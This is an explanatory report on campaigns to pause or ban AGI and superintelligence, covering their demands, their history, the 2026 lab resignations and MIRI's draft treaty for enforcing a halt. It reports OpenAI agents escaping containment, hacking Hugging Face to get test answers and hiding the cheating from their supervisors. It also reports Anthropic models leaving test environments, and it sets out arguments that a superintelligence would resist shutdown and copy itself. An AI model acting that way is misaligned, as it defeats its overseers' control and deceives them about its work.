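# Public campaigns to restrict or halt the development of artificial general intelligence

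## What do the campaigns want stopped, and why?

Since 2023, organised groups in Europe, North America and elsewhere have asked governments and companies to slow, suspend or outlaw the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Some focus instead on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. Their demands range from a worldwide slowdown to destroying every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In this debate, a "halt" can be either a pause, which is a temporary stop that ends once certain conditions hold, or a ban, which is a legal prohibition that is permanent or has conditions for its end.

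### AGI, superintelligence and frontier AI

The first two terms have no settled definitions, and the differences matter because a law has to cover some systems and exclude others. Stop AI, a civil-resistance group that protests at AI companies' offices in San Francisco, uses "AGI" for a system more intelligent and more economically productive than any one person in every field. It cites OpenAI's charter for the economic part of this definition. ControlAI's *Our Campaign*, an older text from a non-profit that lobbies legislators, uses the term for systems "as or more intelligent than humanity", meaning the whole species. That is a much higher bar, and a machine could meet Stop AI's definition years before reaching it.

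AGI may already exist. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, a ban on AGI would cover a model that has already been released. The term is still used loosely, although Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and a large group of co-authors have proposed a measurable definition, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* reported. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a written reply from November 2025 in which Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the British government, referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty" around both AGI and superintelligence.

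The campaigns define superintelligence either by its abilities or by its dangers. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the movement's best-known text, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada instead describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would put the same words into British law.

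A legislator might prefer the second style because security threats are a more familiar subject for laws than levels of intelligence. But if superintelligence simply means AI that can escape oversight, then "superintelligence would escape oversight" is close to true by definition. That leaves open the main question, whether a system that outperformed everyone at mental work would have to be dangerous in this way.

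The easier term, frontier AI, refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from the legal news service Out-Law, describes it as the very latest models under development. GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 and is nowhere near it now, so a pause on frontier AI would apply at whatever level the technology had reached when the pause began.

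### The case for concern

Campaigners worry that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, though nobody has a proven way to control such systems. They also worry that any company that slows down to work on the control problem will lose ground to its competitors.

Many of the leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade, as the Future of Life Institute points out. The campaigners' main argument is that the companies do not know how to control what they are building. Engineers train a modern AI system, a large network, on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result can surprise them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, complains in his endorsement of ControlAI that the companies "freely admit" they know neither how the technology works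 nor how to control it. This is a nuisance with a weak system, but the campaigners fear a system that can out-plan the people trying to correct it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. It would therefore endanger the country that built it as much as any other.

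Sobel's main evidence is an incident from July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Axios adds that the agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The incident is good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their current systems, but weaker evidence for Sobel's conclusion, which concerns systems that nobody has built. Applying it to those systems requires assuming that control gets harder as capability grows and that safety research will not keep up. Both assumptions are plausible, but the incident alone does not establish either of them.

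The third step explains why so many of the demands are international. A company that stops to make its system safer loses ground to one that does not, and countries face the same problem. PauseAI (2024), a volunteer movement with chapters in many countries, concedes that no country or company will give up its competitive advantage for long unless the others do too. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 petition led by popular video creators, says that the race "punishes anyone who slows down". It also says that the heads of all four leading AI companies have publicly called for a slowdown, and that more than 1,300 employees have asked government to make one possible.

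Campaigners also rely on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), whose signatories ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement is striking because of who signed it, but it doesn't call for a pause or a ban, so citing it as expert support for a prohibition overstates what they endorsed.

The campaigns also worry about harms other than extinction. The Future of Life Institute lists economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties before extinction, and Stop AI expects mass unemployment. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still sign most of these texts for other reasons.

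The campaigns disagree about whether anyone could ever solve the control problem. PauseAI thinks researchers might find a solution, but that there may not be one. Stop AI thinks the problem can't be solved. Its members argue that no experiment could prove that an AGI will never want something that leads to human extinction, so nobody should ever build one. This is logically correct, but the same reasoning would rule out aircraft, because no experiment proves that an aircraft will never crash. The argument also needs the premise that humanity could not recover from the first serious failure. Stop AI does hold that premise ("there is no turning off a superintelligence"), but a reader who rejects it has little reason to prefer a permanent ban to a long pause.

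### The demands compared

| Campaign | What would stop | For how long | What would lift the halt | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of general AI systems above a set level of power (GPT-4 in the October 2024 proposal) | Temporary in intent, with no fixed end | A guarantee of safety, plus democratic control | A new international agency, under a treaty between all UN members |
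| Stop AI | All general-purpose AI at or above GPT-4's level, existing models included | Permanently | Nothing | Governments, with a new federal agency in the US |
| ControlAI | Development of superintelligence | No end date | No condition in its Canadian statement | An international "trust but verify" regime; in its British draft bill, ministers and the criminal courts |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
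| Team Human | Nothing outright: a global slowdown of AI | Not specified | Not specified for the slowdown | Major governments by agreement, with an international watchdog |

The words "pause" and "ban" don't reliably indicate how long a halt would last. PauseAI accepts that if the control problem has no solution, governments should never allow the training to resume, so its pause could be permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence uses the harsher word "prohibition" but sets conditions for lifting it.

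PauseAI's 2024 proposal would restrict any general model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4. A new agency would approve both large training runs and the release of models. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that countries keep to their nuclear commitments. Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so on a literal reading these limits would now cover every frontier training run. PauseAI's *About Us* states a simpler goal of pausing work on frontier systems until they are proven safe and there is a way to keep them under democratic control.

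Stop AI's first threshold is the same 10^25 operations, but the group wants governments to destroy any neural network above that threshold, disband the companies devoted to building such models, and track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. Members of the proposed US agency would have to believe that the control problem is impossible to solve, so the agency could not conclude that it is solvable, the one finding that could change the policy. By January 2026, Stop AI was describing itself on social media as calling for a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence. ControlAI's language has also moved from AGI to superintelligence. Whatever the motive, the newer term has a practical advantage, because a campaign against AGI now has to deal with companies announcing that they may already have it.

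ControlAI's demands vary by country. In Canada it wants the government to negotiate an international prohibition, while its *Campaign Statement* for Britain asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Sobel says over 125 parliamentarians support the British statement, but fewer have supported a ban. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach.

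ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's, defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. That is hard to test for before the system exists, so the bill also covers what it calls precursors. These include computing power and automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They also include skills such as breaking into computer systems and manipulating people, when a model can do these things without meaningful human direction.

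Deliberately pursuing that last goal would be a crime in itself, as would work designed to make a model materially better at one of the listed skills. Good intentions would be no defence, so a firm that trained a model to find security holes by attacking systems unaided could be breaking the law even if it only wanted to fix them. Individuals would face up to life imprisonment, and companies a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. ControlAI calls the proposal "surgical". It may be narrower than Stop AI's plan, but it would still restrict work on systems well short of superintelligence.

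In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has combined the two main ideas by asking for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes an agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from frontier systems, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the rules.

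Team Human makes the mildest and vaguest demand. The statement people sign says that AI is outrunning our ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", but doesn't specify how much slower or until when. In an accompanying plan, the organisers propose tracking specialised chips and join the call to build no smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents. Signatories may not all want everything in the plan. One creator, Lindsay Nikole, gives protecting the environment as a reason for signing, while another, Jenny Hoyos, wants to fight misinformation.

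### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the Statement on 22 October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments could lift it only once most scientists agreed that the work will be done safely and under human control, and once the idea had "strong public buy-in".

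The signatories' names drew the attention. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton among the scientists, along with five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The number of signatures is less certain. The Institute has published a figure of 71,390, which includes 5,000 from a parallel petition, but its list of its open letters gives 134,015.

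The signatories disagree about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Bengio, in the same announcement, talks about what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue it at all, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls it immoral and unnecessary. They can all support the Statement because "not before" is compatible with both delay and a permanent ban. American opinion divides in a similar way. In the Institute's accompanying poll, 30 percent of adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and another 34 percent said it should be developed only once it was confirmed safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".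 That figure seems to include everyone except the 5 percent who favoured unregulated development, and the combined 64 percent is the better measure of support for the Statement.

Russell calls the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. He denies that the Statement is a ban, "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Similarly, a drug regulator that withholds a license until the manufacturer shows that a drug is safe has not banned the drug.

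Russell's description fits the first condition fairly well, though the condition is demanding. The signatories want consensus that the work *will* be done safely, which depends on how developers behave as well as on the state of the science. (The later Pro-Human AI Declaration, as it appears on *Say No To Reckless AI*, the petition page of Stop the Race to Replace Humans, has the weaker "can be done".) But his description does not fit the second condition, public buy-in, because a company could satisfy every scientist and still have to wait if voters did not want the technology. That condition rests on the democratic argument that people should have a say over a technology that could change everyone's life, whether or not it is safe. PauseAI demands democratic control for a similar reason.

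The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether the consensus is broad enough, or what would establish public support, such as a poll, vote or treaty. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) defends the Statement as a principle. He argues that, under present conditions, nobody should take an action that has a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, and that it is worth establishing that many people agree before arguing over policy.

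The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has tried to specify the policy. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research. The agreement would stop all work that advances general AI capabilities, possibly for decades, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. For a company that wanted to build superintelligence, this would have nearly the same effect as a ban.

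### What the campaigns would leave alone

Most of these groups say they do not oppose AI in general. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. ControlAI praises specialised AI for science and medicine. The Future of Life Institute wants controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. MIRI would let people keep using current, beneficial applications while work on more capable general systems stopped.

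The exemption does not cleanly separate useful tools from the systems a pause would restrict, because many people now use general-purpose systems for medical questions or research. Under a pause, they would keep today's versions but lose the improvements that a more capable general model might have brought. The size of that loss depends on how much of AI's future benefit narrow tools could deliver by themselves.

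Stop AI is the exception. The group says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, but it would outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and eventually cap the training of any neural network at 10^12 operations. Its members think this would still allow some specialised tools, and compare the limit to the power of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They appear to have confused speed with total computation. Watson's rating was in operations per second, while the cap would count every operation used in training, and an ordinary modern laptop can perform 10^12 operations in seconds. Taken literally, the cap would forbid practically every useful neural network, including cancer detectors.

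## How did the campaigns begin and grow?

The movement began with experts trying to persuade other experts. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The letter relied on the authority of the researchers who had signed it, and the companies did not stop. Campaigners have since directed more of their effort at people who are not involved in building AI.

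### A precedent in weapons control

AI researchers had already joined a public campaign against autonomous weapons. In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which calls for a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The roboticist Noel Sharkey was one of its best-known spokesmen. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute.

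The researchers gave the campaign technical authority, and the organisations lobbied. Joining required little sacrifice from the researchers, who could oppose one military use of their field and keep working in it. However, a researcher at a leading AI company who supports a halt is calling for a stop to their own paid work.

### The six-month letter

The Institute's pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked every AI lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to work on making AI safer and easier to understand. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly.

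*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper written for a course at MIT, reports that the Institute approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the letter, which then gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. PauseAI gave a lower figure, over 33,000, when it advertised a protest in February 2024. Later checking may explain some of the difference, since fake names had appeared on the letter in its first days.

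Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 signatories to find out what they believed. They chose the first hundred who had public email addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They got 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person, while others filled in online forms.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Some disliked the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears, and many worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, AI weapons and people's emotional attachment to chatbots.

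They did agree that AI development was moving too fast, and they thought a public statement might help. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, said the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought regulators could change things, though a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably, would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

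The sample is small, only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and MIT is over-represented. The study also can't show what the tens of thousands of later signatories thought. But it covers some of the early experts whose names gave the letter credibility, and they were well placed to judge whether the labs would stop. Campaigners have weak grounds for counting the signatures as expert votes for a pause.

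No leading lab paused, and Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter did much better at getting people to talk about the risks, which is what many of the interviewees had hoped for. The obvious next step was to recruit people who would keep calling for a pause.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks from AI. The group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A protest there could address both Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main backer, and the European Union policymakers who were then negotiating the AI Act.

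The Institute's letter had depended on famous signatories. Anyone could join a PauseAI protest, but hardly anyone did at first. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, recalls that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, came to its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023.

Stop AI grew out of a group called No AGI. On 12 February 2024, No AGI and PauseAI protested together at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, with Sam Kirchner representing No AGI and Holly Elmore PauseAI's American branch. Apart from their concerns about superintelligence, the protesters wanted OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon. OpenAI had just deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy and was taking on the Pentagon as a client.

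PauseAI has since added a note to its event page identifying No AGI as the group now called Stop AI. The note gives no reason for the name change, but the original announcement contains a clue to the group's thinking. Kirchner spoke of a "Psychological Threat" to the many people who find meaning in their work and do not want an AGI to do it for them, even if the AGI is perfectly safe. Someone who believes this has no reason to lift a halt once researchers solve the control problem. A permanent ban, which Stop AI now demands, fits that belief better than a pause does.

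The two groups also publicly distanced themselves from each other. In a November 2025 note, PauseAI condemned threats of violence that it linked to Kirchner and said he had never been a member.

Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, previously worked on policy at Conjecture, a London AI company. By the autumn of 2023, ControlAI was campaigning around the British government's first AI Safety Summit. By its own account, it runs a professional operation that drafts laws, seeks press coverage, makes videos and lobbies policymakers. It wants to reach the public as well as parliamentarians, and counts several viral videos among its achievements.

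### The quieter years

The campaigns continued after 2023 with little public notice. PauseAI protested outside the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, held protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and organised a larger international protest for the French summit in February 2025 that extended to Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The timing shows that the group was still trying to reach the few officials and executives who attended summits, and hoping that the press would spread its message.

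In June 2025 PauseAI held what was then its biggest protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI also ran its first training event for activists, PauseCon.

The most prominent warnings of this period came from people leaving the labs. In May 2024 OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling superintelligence. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that much of the public saw the departures as an internal company story because OpenAI's board had briefly ousted its chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier.

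### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI, the research institute whose draft treaty would stop general AI research for decades, spent most of its history on technical work that few people outside the field read. In early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its best-known product since then is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It was published in September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list.

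Yudkowsky had refused to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little. A week after its publication he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down large training runs everywhere, indefinitely. The book is a longer case for that position.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training, which adjusts a system until its outputs score well, also instills whatever drives produce those outputs. They expect these drives to match what the developers wanted only under conditions like those in training. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

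A superintelligence whose drives were slightly off in this way would have little use for people, could use the resources that keep them alive for many other purposes, and would win any conflict. The developers would get only one attempt, because the first system strong enough to reveal the mistake would also be strong enough to stop them from fixing it.

The argument depends heavily on this last point. Many critics accept that training produces imperfect copies of what developers want, but they doubt that the imperfections must be fatal and expect developers to find and correct them in weaker systems first. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a weak system differs so much from one able to overpower its makers that success with the first is little evidence of success with the second. Settling this by experiment would require building the dangerous system, which is partly why they oppose trying.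 The book's title expresses near-certainty, but an argument about what might go wrong on a first attempt is better support for a serious risk than for a certain outcome.

The book gave campaigners something to hand to a friend or a legislator. The Statement on Superintelligence followed a month later, signed by actors, broadcasters and clergy as well as scientists. Street protests also grew. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, says that over 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta in February 2026. The march was much larger than the two-person protest of 2023, but still small by London's standards.

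### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

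Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic backed him, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on aligning AI with human intentions, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

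Some later accounts merged these statements. Foot, for example, wrote of a 10 percent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade". Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade without giving a probability, and Hubinger's probability was for the next ten years, to 2036.

Coxon told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. His posts are evidence of what people inside the labs believe, but they don't establish that those beliefs are correct. Axios conceded that outsiders could not check such vague warnings.

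Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and critics suspected that Coxon's and Hubinger's statements were marketing. Coxon's finances make this seem unlikely, because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but a post accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise their price. The suspicion is harder to rule out for Hubinger, who still worked for Anthropic, although admitting that a company has no plan for controlling its product is a risky way to market it.

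### Why did this warning spread?

The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) said that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other outlets counted views, which can include several from the same person. Mills reported over 115 million views by the evening of 9 September, and *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, reported 169 million by 13 September. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views in 2024. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, his post got about 1 million views in two days, according to Lichtenberg.

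Geoffrey Hinton had already left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that it causes human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists similar figures, with Musk going as high as 20 percent and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, giving a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

Axios suggests that the audience changed. Inside a lab, "10 percent" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. Most people hear it as they would hear an airline admit that one flight in ten might crash. This probably explains why the number so shocked people hearing it for the first time, but not why so many first heard it in September 2026, when Hinton's estimate had been available for years.

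Hubinger's support is a more plausible reason the warning spread. A departing employee may have a grievance, but a senior scientist at the same company publicly agreed under his own name and kept his job. Axios said this made the warning "vastly more explosive". That is hard to check because Hubinger replied on the first night, so his effect on the early view counts can't be separated from Coxon's.

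Lichtenberg's main explanation is political. When Hinton resigned, data centres were not a public issue. Polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, and by September 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing. Many people were therefore ready to think badly of AI companies. This explanation fits the September case, but fits the earlier ones less well. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and his post seems to have done worse than Leike's, although the counts cover different lengths of time. In addition, people who dislike data centres tend to complain about electricity bills, which would not obviously lead them to share a post about extinction.

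The summer's break-outs fit the timing better. Anthropic's models had also got out of their test environments, and Anthropic and OpenAI made their announcements about a week apart. People had now seen loss of control of AI in the news, and Coxon cited these incidents as evidence of the danger. But the break-outs can't be the whole explanation. In July, AI company employees, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, appealed to the US government for tools to pace development. They were far more senior than Coxon but had far less effect. A letter about pacing tools is much less gripping than a young man quitting his job and saying that his colleagues fear for everyone's lives.

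Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering possibility, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing it, so they repeat it, and others then see it more often. A well-timed repost or a quirk of X's ranking system can start the process by accident. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right. But this explanation would fit almost anything that goes viral, and Lichtenberg offers no data on how the posts spread.

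The best guess is that the break-outs made the warning believable, Hubinger made it hard to dismiss, and how far it spread depended on luck. This judgement rests on a handful of cases. A much better one would require data on who shared the posts and what those people had believed beforehand.

Politicians reacted within days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce his bill. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI, as paddo recounts.

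### The protests that followed

PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street about a week after the posts. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates the protest to Wednesday 16 September, while Foot dates it to the Tuesday. Foot writes that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in the preceding days. Miller said that "suddenly the message clicks" after three years of steady growth.

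Far fewer people joined street protests than signed up, which takes only a minute. On 17 September about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Critics doubted that the protests were spontaneous. On the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked protests in San Francisco, Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington. T-shirts do show that somebody organised a protest, as is true of most protests, but not that the protesters were insincere.

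A broader coalition, the non-profit Irreplaceable, held a national walkout on 20 October to "freeze AI", with rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded Irreplaceable, and that it launched in August, before Coxon resigned. The campaign therefore began before the September warnings, but its organisers later drew on them. On the walkout's sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, they quoted Hubinger's estimate and listed partners that included the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United.

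The walkout was widespread, but turnout was low where reporters counted. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, roughly as many as at the September rally, and some of their signs were about water and data centres. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students took part at one campus, SUNY Purchase.

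The clearest growth was in London. CiudadCCS reported that nearly 1,000 people, most of them young, joined PauseAI UK's march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. That would be about three times the February turnout, but the increase may have been smaller, since Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported only "hundreds" there. Jordan Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) reports that PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far. One marcher compared a worldwide ban on superintelligence to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

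Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds more marched the same route in a "March Against the Machines", behind giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, organised it with a newer British group called Pull The Plug. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but the organisers were not asking for a halt to AGI. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and democratic oversight. It objects to misinformation, surveillance, copyright problems, data centres and harm to marginalised groups, and does not mention extinction.

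## Could a halt work, and what do its opponents say?

The most detailed explanation of how governments would enforce a halt is MIRI's draft international agreement, a text of fifteen articles that the institute published in November 2025. MIRI offers the text as an illustration and calls its numbers best guesses, but the numbers are specific enough to dispute.

### How the draft agreement would work

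Companies make AI more capable by using more computing power and finding better training methods. Computing power is much easier to police, because it comes from expensive, specialised chips. The agreement therefore starts with a limit on how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or oversight |
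| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, written approval from inspectors, and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a finished model | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the 10^25 operations in PauseAI's and Stop AI's proposals, and slightly less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time. MIRI set it low because training methods keep improving and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The 50 to 100 models that already exceeded the limit by mid-2025 could stay in use. An international technical body could allow larger runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

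To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while smaller clusters might have to move. Someone could hide a cluster of 16 chips, but would struggle to do much with it, because it would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

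Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print them.

Inspectors at a data centre would have to tell whether the chips were running an existing model, which the agreement allows, or training a new one. They could watch power use, or repeat some of the declared computations to see if the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running an existing model. If they still couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

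Limits on computing would not stay effective for long by themselves. MIRI uses an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations could match, after four years, what once took 81 times as many operations, which is about eight times PauseAI's limit. MIRI would therefore ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Under its proposal, the United States and China would interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

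The same two countries would run the agreement through an executive council, which others could join later. If a member suspected a secret project, the council could order an inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access.

The council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are China and the United States. As drafted, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. MIRI partly makes up for this by relying on both countries' intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum. But a suspicious government might still have to act on intelligence alone.

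Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to a country that stayed out. If that country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its systems, seize its chips and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

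MIRI cites the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but they are a poor guide to the countries that matter most. China, Russia and the United States have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not, and any government would think much harder before bombing one of them. MIRI acknowledges that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The threat of force might well deter a small country, but between the United States and China the agreement would survive only as long as both governments believed that superintelligence endangered them too.

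Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in aligning AI with human intentions and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. MIRI thinks that could take decades.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a shorter and very different delay. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. It gives something like the plan a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

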